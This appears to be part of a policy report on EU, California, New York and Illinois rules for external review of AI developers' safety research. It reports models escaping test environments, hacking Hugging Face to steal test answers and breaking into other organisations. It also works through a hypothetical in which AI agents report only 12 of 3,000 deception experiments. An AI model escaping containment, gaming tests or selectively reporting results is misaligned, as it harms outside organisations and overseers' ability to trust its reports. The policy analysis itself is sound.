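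The Commission tried having a network of evaluators peer-review third-party assessments at a workshop in spring 2025, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* (2025). The workshop was meant to help prepare rules on how to conduct evaluations, and the Commission planned no more like it.

The rule on outside evaluation mostly doesn't apply to models that a company uses only internally. The full assessment is compulsory before sale and when a later change calls for a new report, and neither occasion arises for a model that never goes on sale. Signatories do promise to develop or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and the chapter's definition of "use" includes their own use. They also run lighter tests throughout development, but these don't have to meet the standards of Appendix 3, which include outside evaluation.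 A worrying result in a lighter test can lead to a full assessment, but the company may extend its own testing instead.

The AI Office learns something about internal use from the reports on models that are for sale. In them, a company must describe how it uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline how it plans to use AI to improve the model over the next six months. This information could alert officials to a large programme of AI-produced research without giving them any of the results.

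So far, the AI Office is only collecting ideas about a stronger form of access, which the Code does not require. In November 2026 it invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes these as extended assessments in which independent outsiders get employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents. The workshop's questions include whether evaluators should see models that the company uses only internally, what they may publish, and how a report should indicate that the company has cut something. Evaluators with this access could do a research review.

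### How signatories apply it

OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code, as Daws reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (2026). The AI Office also meets signatories in a taskforce. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the safety discussion that month covered monitoring models after release and clauses that let a developer proceed if competitors deploy unsafe systems.

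The public has no guaranteed way to learn whether a company has used an exemption from outside testing. The company gives its justification in the full report to the AI Office, but the published summary need only describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards at a high level. Voluntary publications can help but may not settle the question. For example, METR has tested Anthropic's models and reviewed its risk reports, but this does not in itself establish that Anthropic counted METR as its evaluator under Appendix 3.5. Readers would also need to know which model METR tested, for which risk and on what terms. The AI Office can find out more, and has been sending companies formal requests for information since 24 August 2026, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

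### The test case

The company whose AI agents reported 12 of their 3,000 experiments on deception intends to use its model only internally, so it does not have to send the AI Office a model report or bring in an outside evaluator. If it has signed the Code, it has promised to use the model only if the risks are acceptable, but it can rely on the agents' study to conclude that they are.

If the company then decides to sell the model, an outside evaluator would have to test it for deception, which is part of the risk of losing control. The evaluator should get the version with the fewest safeguards. If that version never went through the new training, comparing it with the trained version would give some evidence of whether the training works on this model. The evaluator still wouldn't know what happened in the 2,988 unreported runs.

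The company would have to send the AI Office all evaluation results relevant to the model's risks. It could argue that the missing runs don't count because they were development work on earlier versions. The AI Office could disagree, since signatories have accepted that the Code should be read in light of its purpose, but only if it knew the runs existed. The report must also cover the limitations of each safeguard. The chapter's example is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to detect, which is a worry for a method meant to reduce deception.

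If the new model scores no higher than one already on sale, the company might avoid the outside test by claiming that the two are similarly safe. It would have to show that it knew of no difference that made the new model more dangerous, and the agents' report of 12 successful experiments would support that claim.

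## The European Commission's powers to inspect developers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models, test the models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines. Signing the Code of Practice doesn't exempt a company from these powers, although the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

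The Commission's powers are in Articles 90 to 93 and Article 101 of the AI Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August 2026, contains much of the practical detail.

### Requests for documents

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, including evaluation results. It can also ask for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies with the Act (Future of Life Institute, *Article 91*). The Commission does not have to suspect a violation first.

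A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what information is required and set a deadline. The AI Office may, but need not, first hold a formal conversation with the company, called a structured dialogue. A company's lawyers can answer on its behalf, but the company remains responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

The Commission must specify the information it requests, which limits what it can obtain. Officials who know about a study can ask for its data. If they don't know about it, they can still ask for every test of a particular safeguard, but the company's staff then decide which experiments count as tests.

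Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request or supplies bad information. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to a company that withholds access to a model, ignores an order or breaks the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

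### Evaluations of a model

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model in two situations. It may check whether the provider complies with the Act if the provider's answers to the Office's requests for information were insufficient. It may also investigate the EU-wide risks of a model with systemic risk, even if it hasn't requested documents first. In both cases it must consult the AI Board.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* mentions access to source code and access through an API, the interface that software uses to send requests to a model. The more detailed implementing rules let the Commission ask for access to the model's parameters and hosting infrastructure, and for the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The Commission's access may include every level that the company gives its own employees.

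The Commission must set out the technical means of access and the deadline in a decision, and the access must suit the aims of the evaluation. It may specify a minimum connection speed so that a company can't obstruct a test by slowing it down. If necessary to keep the evaluation confidential, it can make the company switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. These rules are much firmer than the Code, under which the developer can dispute how much access its outside evaluator needs.

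The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the work, either through an open call or directly from its scientific panel. Before appointing an expert, it considers any ownership, management, staff or resources shared with AI providers, and any contracts with them over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. This flexibility is probably necessary, because many people with experience testing frontier models gained it by working with developers. The company can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

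Article 92 grants access to the model, not to the experiments behind the developer's safety claims, so even employee-level access would not be enough for a research review. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue about the company's "internal testing of the model" and its safeguards. To compel the company to produce records of that testing, the Office would more naturally use Article 91, so a thorough research review would need both powers.

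The Commission would also need staff to inspect developers. In June 2026, about 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, as Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, according to Mätzler, and outside experts could add to its capacity.

### Orders and market restrictions

Under Article 93, the Commission can "request" three kinds of measures where necessary and appropriate:

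- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the EU representative;
- steps to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern about one;
- restriction of the model's sale, withdrawal from the market or recall.

A company that doesn't comply with a request faces the same fine as before, so the request is in effect mandatory. The AI Office may again start with a structured dialogue. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

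Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission order companies to comply with some of their duties, but not the duties in Article 55 to evaluate a model and assess its systemic risks. The Commission therefore can't use this power to make a company redo a poor safety study. It could fine the company for breaching Article 55, or run its own evaluation and then demand better safeguards. The threat of a fine would probably persuade most companies to redo the study anyway.

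The implementing rules also let the Commission order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market. It can do so if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the evidence at first sight shows an infringement. Articles 90 to 93 do not mention interim measures, so a company might ask the Court of Justice of the European Union whether implementing rules can create them.

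### Alerts from the scientific panel

In June 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel for two-year terms, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk.

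The alert must give reasons, describe the facts and name a contact at the company. It can include information the panel gathered itself. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Stieffatre of Agence Europe. After informing the AI Board, the Commission can use any of its other powers to investigate.

An alert does not oblige the company to do anything, and the company risks a fine only if it refuses a request that follows. The panel can't compel a company to hand over documents, but it can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work. This gives outside scientists a way to start an inquiry if they already know enough to explain their suspicion.

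### From an inquiry to a fine

The Commission can request documents, evaluate a model and order measures without opening formal proceedings, but it must open them to impose a fine. During proceedings, it sends the company its preliminary findings, and the company gets at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The company can also see the documents behind the findings, with confidential parts removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file under strict conditions.

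The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine the Commission imposes. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case, but it can reopen it if the company gave incomplete or misleading information. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct in question or, if the conduct continued, from the date it ended. Each request for information restarts this period, normally up to a maximum of ten years in total. Officials may therefore still be interested in an old safety study after newer models have replaced the one it concerned.

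Articles 91 to 93 do not let officials enter a company's offices and take records. A company that thought its records were damaging enough might pay the fine rather than hand them over. But the Commission could also restrict the model's sale, so refusing would be risky for a company that wants to keep selling in the EU.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first big test of these powers came from incidents during AI companies' evaluations of their own models. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets. The Next Web reported that they did it to steal the test's hidden answers. On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also reached the internet during testing and had hacked into three other organisations (Fortune, 2026).

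These were failures of internal safety research as well as of security. A test environment is supposed to contain a model while staff find out what it can do. If the model obtains the answers to a test, its score no longer measures the ability being tested.

Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that the Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July, two days before its powers began. Both companies also gave it documents voluntarily.

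The Commission sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm acts as EU representative for some providers, says those with systemic-risk models also received questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

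On 9 October, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic was whether the models run in environments they cannot escape. She also said that day that the EU's existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Five days later, in Dublin, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

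Euronews named the two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, the same day in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Constantin's account of that story in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), the AI Office judged the documents the companies had supplied voluntarily to be insufficient, then sent them formal requests. The public knew about the incidents from voluntary disclosure, but the regulator still lacked enough information to judge how the companies had handled the risk.

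On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission had asked for more detail on the breaches and on whether they affected organisations in the EU. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, it had not announced any formal proceedings.

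Both companies disclosed their incidents before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained its power to fine. They could argue that the Commission can't punish earlier conduct, even though the duties for providers of general-purpose models had already applied for a year. The Commission would have a stronger case if a company kept relying on a poor risk assessment after that date, or gave an incomplete answer to one of the Commission's requests.

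### The dispute over research and testing

The larger problem is that the Act may not apply to this testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Constantin reports that lawyers argue this exclusion covers the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, in Article 3(63), excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The Commission's powers to request documents and test models, under Articles 91 and 92, apply to general-purpose models and their providers. The definition therefore supports the view that the Commission can neither request documents about an unreleased model in a laboratory nor test it, because the model is not yet a general-purpose model in the legal sense.

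People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could nevertheless count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The best support in the Act's text is Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from *developing* a model as well as from selling or using it. If the Act never applied before release, the word "developing" would have little effect. Long before a model goes on sale, its provider may also have to notify the Commission that the model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk.

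The companies have a decent answer on Article 55. Developers keep training and testing models after release, so the article's reference to development could cover that later work and leave research before release exempt. The notification rule is harder to explain this way, but it only requires the company to tell the Commission that the model exists and has reached the threshold. It does not require the company to have already done a full risk assessment.

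Article 2(8) has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which remains subject to the Act. The Act defines this testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An accidental escape in which an agent attacks another company's systems doesn't fit that definition well, even though the agent is acting in the real world.

The other exclusion, Article 2(6), covers models that a company develops and puts into service specifically and solely for scientific research. It is less useful to a frontier developer, because a model that the company also sells or uses to write product code is not solely for research. It might protect a specialised research model that is never used outside the laboratory.

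Much could depend on which models were involved. If one was already on sale in the EU when the test took place, the exemption for work before release would be hard to invoke. The Next Web describes one of OpenAI's models as the company's flagship, which suggests it may have been on sale but doesn't prove it. The text seems to support the lawyers' reading more strongly for a model that nobody outside the company could use yet.

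The Commission may be able to get information without winning this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models, and Article 91 lets the Commission request any information necessary to assess whether a provider complies with the Act. Whether a company contains its models properly during testing is relevant to its risk assessments for the models it sells. The Commission would need a firmer legal basis to fine a company for the escape itself.

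### When internal use counts as placing on the market

The exemption for research before release raises the question of how the Act applies to a model that is never released. A developer might keep its best model for its own staff and let it do research for years. The AI Office is following this kind of use. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside advisers, on the automation of AI research and development.

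On a narrow reading, a company places a model on the market only when it first supplies the model to others in the EU as part of its business. Using the model to help its own engineers does not count, however powerful the model is. On this reading, a company that only uses a model internally is not its provider, so Article 55 does not apply to the company for that model. The reading follows the ordinary meaning of the words, and the definitions in Article 3 of the Act support it.

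A broader reading relies on Recital 97, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's purpose. Under that recital, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) summarises it, a model also counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and sells that system or puts it into service. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes a company's own use of it in the EU.

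The recital makes an exception for internal use, but the company must meet all three of its conditions:

1. It uses the model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others.
2. The use does not affect people's rights.
3. The model does not have systemic risk.

A frontier model would normally fail the third condition. An AI research agent might also fail the first if the company needs it to build its products. On this reading, a company can bring a frontier model under Article 55 by using it internally, without selling it.

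This interpretation makes sense given the Act's purpose, since a model can escape or help an employee do harm whether or not it has customers. But while courts use recitals to interpret a law, a recital can't override the articles, which define a provider of a general-purpose model as someone who places it on the market. It's also hard to see how an American developer has put its agents into service in the EU if they run on American servers for American staff.

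The Commission's summary suggests that it would favour the broader reading, at least for systems used in the EU. A court would probably have to settle the question, and companies have good reason to contest the broader reading, which would open much of their internal use to inspection.

### The test case

Suppose the company whose AI agents reported 12 of their 3,000 experiments decides to sell the model in the EU and cites the agents' study in its risk assessment. The AI Office could then make a good case for demanding all 3,000 run records under Article 91. It would need them to judge whether the company properly assessed the risk of deception, because the study's result may depend heavily on how the agents chose those 12 runs.

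Article 2(8) frees a company from the Act's duties while it does research before release. The company might argue that this exemption covers its experiments, but it would be odd if the company could rely on them to justify a model on sale while keeping the data from the regulator. The reference to internal testing in Article 92 suggests that the legislators expected officials to ask about such work.

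Officials would still have to word their request carefully, because a request for the study might get them only the agents' report and the 20 transcripts. If they requested every run of the training method, including failed and unreported ones, the company would have to hand over the 2,988 missing records or risk a fine for an incomplete answer. However, it could supply only what it had kept, and the Act does not specifically require a registry of runs.

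In the original version of the case, the company uses the model only internally. If "placing on the market" is read narrowly, the AI Office could not demand records on the ground that this model must comply with Article 55. If the phrase is read more broadly and the company uses the model in the EU, the AI Office could demand them on that ground, and the company would take a risk by refusing before a court had decided which reading was correct.

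If the company sells other models in the EU, the AI Office could also ask whether the company used the same training method on them or tested them with the internal model. If so, the run records might be necessary to assess those models, and the AI Office could demand them on that basis. If there is no such link, and the narrow reading is correct, the company could lawfully withhold all 3,000 records.

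## California and New York: disclosure without compulsory audit

The frontier AI laws of California and New York rely mostly on what developers report about themselves, and neither law requires a company to hire an outside auditor. California's legislature passed a bill with compulsory audits in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025, an Assembly committee added an audit clause to the next bill, but later amendments removed it.

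### The audit clause in SB 1047

The 2024 bill, Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Wiener's next bill, describes SB 1047's requirements. Before training a model, developers would have had to adopt a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, they would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm. They would also have had to retain a third-party auditor to assess their compliance independently, every year according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). A new state board would have set the auditing standards, and the Attorney General could have demanded unredacted records.

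The audit under SB 1047 was a compliance audit, but a demanding one, because the bill prohibited releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An auditor could hardly confirm that a company had obeyed that rule without looking at the research behind its risk assessment.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards even to basic uses of the models it covered. He also wanted rules based on more evidence about where the technology was heading. These objections concern the bill's scope and strictness more than who would check the models.

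### The audit planned for 2030

After the veto, Newsom asked for advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". It argued that disclosure can reveal only what developers know, and that developers don't fully understand the risks of their own models. Outside evaluators are far more numerous, come from more varied backgrounds and have no commercial ties to the developer.

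The point about commercial ties supports giving access to unpaid researchers more than it supports audits, since developers pay their auditors. But the Assembly committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, used the report to argue for audits. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, had no audit clause when it reached the committee in July 2025, and he agreed to add one.

From 2030, large developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have received all the information needed to judge whether the company had followed its safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about the company's practices. Within 30 days of finishing, the auditor would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary. The amendments would also have made auditors liable to fines.

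The committee compared unaudited developers to students who grade their own exams. The main argument against requiring audits was that the auditing industry wasn't ready. Commenters on a draft of the experts' report had complained that the field was immature, lacked standards and had trouble getting access to models. The committee answered that a legal requirement would create demand for auditors and that a start date of 2030 gave the market four years to grow. That is a sensible answer to the shortage of auditors, which also affects certification in the EU, but the delay would have left the fastest years of AI development so far without any audits.

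The clause didn't last the summer. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show it in one draft and not in the next. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two industry groups, opposed the bill as a whole, and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless it was amended. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened it. In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed several other cuts. Together, the changes removed most of what would have helped an outsider check a company's research:

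| | SB 53 in summer 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published on the company's website | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Outsiders who assessed a model | Their access, their independence and any limits on what they could disclose | The extent of their involvement |
| Reproducibility | The company says how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments | No such duty |
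| False statements about risk | Prohibited | Prohibited, unless reasonable and made in good faith |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

Even the preamble changed between the July and September texts. According to the July text, "a significant information asymmetry can develop" between companies and the public when companies research the effects of their own technology. In the September text, which AGORA reproduces, that clause is reduced to a statement that public trust would benefit from more information about what frontier AI can do.

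### Complying without an outside reviewer

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires a large developer's framework to cover its use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. All frontier developers must give basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, in the transparency report that accompanies it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card, the technical document many companies already release with a model, can serve as the report.

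A large developer that has never let an outsider check its research can still meet SB 53's requirements on outside review by making two true statements. It can state in its framework that its own staff assess catastrophic risk and that it will consider outside evaluators if it lacks expertise. It can then state in its transparency report that no third party took part in assessing the new model.

SB 53 makes large developers comply with their own frameworks, so a company could be fined for skipping an outside evaluation only if it had promised one. Promising to have every model evaluated therefore increases a company's legal risk, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the commitment vague. A company can also weaken a promise later if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

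The disclosure is still useful because customers and journalists can see which companies use outside evaluators and ask the others why they don't. A company also can't lawfully claim a review that never happened. But the law doesn't specify how much detail a company must give about the "extent" of the evaluators' involvement. A company might write that an outside firm tested the model's hacking skills without saying how long the firm had or whether it saw any of the company's own data.

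### Summaries of internal use

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer informs the office in writing of another reasonable schedule.

The statute doesn't define "internal use." Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) suggested that the term might refer to updates or modifications to a model. The more natural reading is a company's use of its own model, including as a research agent. On that reading, these summaries are the main way California learns about risks from AI-produced research before a model is released.

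The risk assessment summaries that companies submit under SB 53 are a limited source of information. The law doesn't prescribe how a company should assess the risk or how long the summary should be, and the company does not have to attach any data. If an official finds a summary implausible, the office can ask for the studies behind it, but SB 53 doesn't require the company to provide them. The July version of the bill would have let any researcher read the assessments themselves. Under the enacted law, the summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests, so checking them is up to the state's staff.

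### False statements and enforcement

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not misstate their compliance with their own frameworks. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The European Commission could fine the same company at least 15 times as much.

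The Attorney General also has to learn of a violation before enforcing the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without compulsory third-party verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This seems right. A leak or a whistleblower might expose a forged test result, but probably not a poorly designed experiment, since the people who know about it may think it is fine.

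A poorly designed experiment may not violate SB 53. METR found ordinary research mistakes in the survey behind Anthropic's February risk report, and the law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably protect a company that relied on such a survey. METR found the mistakes because Anthropic had let it review the company's argument, which SB 53 did not require.

The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* approves of the law's limited scope, but says its value will depend on how the state carries it out and whether it keeps the definition of a frontier model up to date. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises the law for not requiring independent audits or traceable decisions, but notes that California's politicians had already rejected stronger measures.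 After the veto of SB 1047, a disclosure law may have been the only kind that could realistically have been enacted.

### Carnegie's assessment

*Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, is the most detailed study of how to put SB 53 into practice. The Carnegie Endowment published it in November 2026, and the group that wrote it included some of the people who worked on the 2025 experts' report. The study describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims.

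SB 53 does much more for the first half of this plan than for the second. To verify a company's claim, an official needs evidence other than the company's own summary, and the law provides little of it. Singer and colleagues seem to recognise at least part of the problem, and they don't think SB 53 should be final. They write that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

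California still has important choices to make, including how detailed companies' frameworks should be, and this could matter a lot for outside review. Companies would have little reason to write more than a single vague sentence on third parties if the state accepted that. If the state expected them to say which risks outsiders assess and what those outsiders can see, the frameworks would at least show where outside review is missing.

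The state will need experts to make these judgments, and it has started to hire them. Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, now works at OES. But the state is competing for experts with the companies it oversees. Cuéllar, who helped write both reports, has since joined Anthropic, and one of the November report's advisers is now at OpenAI.

### Auditors that nobody has to hire

In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organisations (IVOs). According to Moses, the criteria for choosing them are due by 1 May 2027. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

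Neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit. SB 813 offers an incentive instead. If someone later sues a company over harm from its AI, an IVO's audit of the company is, as Moses puts it, "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability. A company that fears large lawsuits might think an audit worth paying for, but one with something to hide can decline it.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors. The state must set up a register by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit". This is a compliance audit rather than a review of research. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the law defines it as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law.

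OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing and California might end up with its own rules. This concern is fair for auditing in general but weaker when no developer has to buy an audit.

Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1405 but has her own concern about auditors. She told CalMatters that evaluators admit they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in, as Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) reports. Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the credits that covered $400,000 worth of AI model use in METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face hack. Outside reviewers who need an AI model to read through the evidence may therefore also depend on the company under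 review to pay for it. Registration alone wouldn't change that. The state would have to fund some of the work or make developers pay into a common pool.

California may yet make outside review compulsory. Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September, after reports of AI agents defeating companies' security measures. According to Moses, the order directed state agencies to speed up the new audit laws and to consider mandatory verification and auditors embedded inside companies. The state published its recommendations two months later. As summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include baseline standards set by the state and compulsory independent testing and verification "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment".

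That wording would cover models that a company hasn't released, which the rest of California's law barely covers. Whether it would also cover the company's safety studies depends on what lawmakers mean by verification. A law could require an outsider to test each model repeatedly during training without giving that outsider the right to see the company's own experiments.

Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027, and said that companies "do not get to grade their own safety" (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). New California laws usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of the legislature votes to treat them as urgent. A bill passed in 2027 without that vote would therefore take effect in 2028, the same year as the compulsory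 audit in Illinois.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, went through a similar process to SB 53. In July 2025 the California committee, citing an early version of RAISE, called compulsory third-party audits "arguably the most significant difference" between the two bills, but the act New York adopted has no audit duty. The committee also described fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat offences. The maximum for a first violation is now $1 million, according to a November 2026 article in The Paypers.

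The remaining requirements in New York's law resemble California's. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the New York, California and Illinois laws together as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

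The shorter deadline for reporting incidents helps officials respond to an emergency. It does less for research review, because a flawed study is not itself an incident. An incident report could still lead officials to a flawed study, for example if a model escaped from a test environment that the company's researchers had declared secure. By then the company would already have relied on the study.

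New York may be able to go further without a new statute. The RAISE Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that oversees developers and can make rules. A rule requiring companies to disclose more about their outside reviewers, such as who they were and what data they saw, would fit well with a law about transparency. A rule requiring companies to keep records of safety experiments might also fit, if officials needed those records to check what companies had published.

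A rule that forced companies to hire auditors would be much easier to challenge. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a health agency's restrictions on indoor smoking because the agency had made a policy choice that belonged to the legislature. One reason was that lawmakers had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the issue. A developer could point to the audit clause in the early version of RAISE and argue that the legislature had considered and rejected compulsory audits. The office might reply that it has more expertise in AI than lawmakers do, but asking the legislature for explicit power would be safer.

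### The test case

The company in the test case uses its model only internally, so California doesn't require it to publish a transparency report. If it is a large frontier developer, it has to send OES a summary of its risk assessment. The summary might contain one sentence on the agents' study, for instance that a new training method cut deceptive answers from 6% to below 1%. OES would not receive the agents' report or the 20 transcripts, and it might never learn that 3,000 experiments took place.

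The 6% of deceptive answers wouldn't be a reportable incident either. SB 53's definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but not in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

If the 2,988 unreported runs showed no improvement, the sentence in the summary would be misleading. The Attorney General would then have to deal with the good-faith exception. Staff had read the agents' report and believed it, so the dispute would be over whether that belief was reasonable. The company would be in a stronger position if it had asked its agents how they chose the 12 runs. But it is hard to see how the case would start, because the evidence is in logs that no outsider has a right to see. SB 53's five-year retention rule applies to documents that the company publishes with redactions, not to experiment logs.

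SB 813 would make hiring an IVO optional, and an IVO that audited only for compliance would pass the study. In New York, the company's framework would describe how it assesses risks in general but would not include this study's results. The office could learn about the missing runs if it made a rule requiring companies to state how many experiments they ran for each safety result they rely on. Such a rule would place very little burden on a company, and an official who saw the figures 12 and 3,000 side by side would have a reason to ask for the rest.

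## Illinois: a compulsory annual audit

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement into law on 6 July 2026 as part of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Public Act 104-0538), which otherwise follows the California and New York statutes closely. No other US state has a compulsory audit of this kind. Illinois enacted the law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

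The audit clause is section 10(d) of the Act. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a frontier AI framework and to hire an auditor start on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports might not appear until 2029. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies consider a trial audit before 2028. The Act wouldn't require them to publish the results, so they could find and fix problems in private.

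### Choosing the auditor

The developer picks its own auditor, who must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably meet that condition by bringing in a few specialists. The Act doesn't require the specialists to lead the audit, but the report must list everyone who took part.

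The company and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The company can pay for the audit, but whether it pays and how much can't depend on the result. An auditor therefore can't own shares in the company or receive a bonus for a clean report. The rules don't stop a company from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year.

The Act also does not define "financial interest." Because it expressly allows payment for services, a court might not treat ordinary fees as a financial interest, even if an auditor earned most of its income from one developer.

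### Access and the auditor's report

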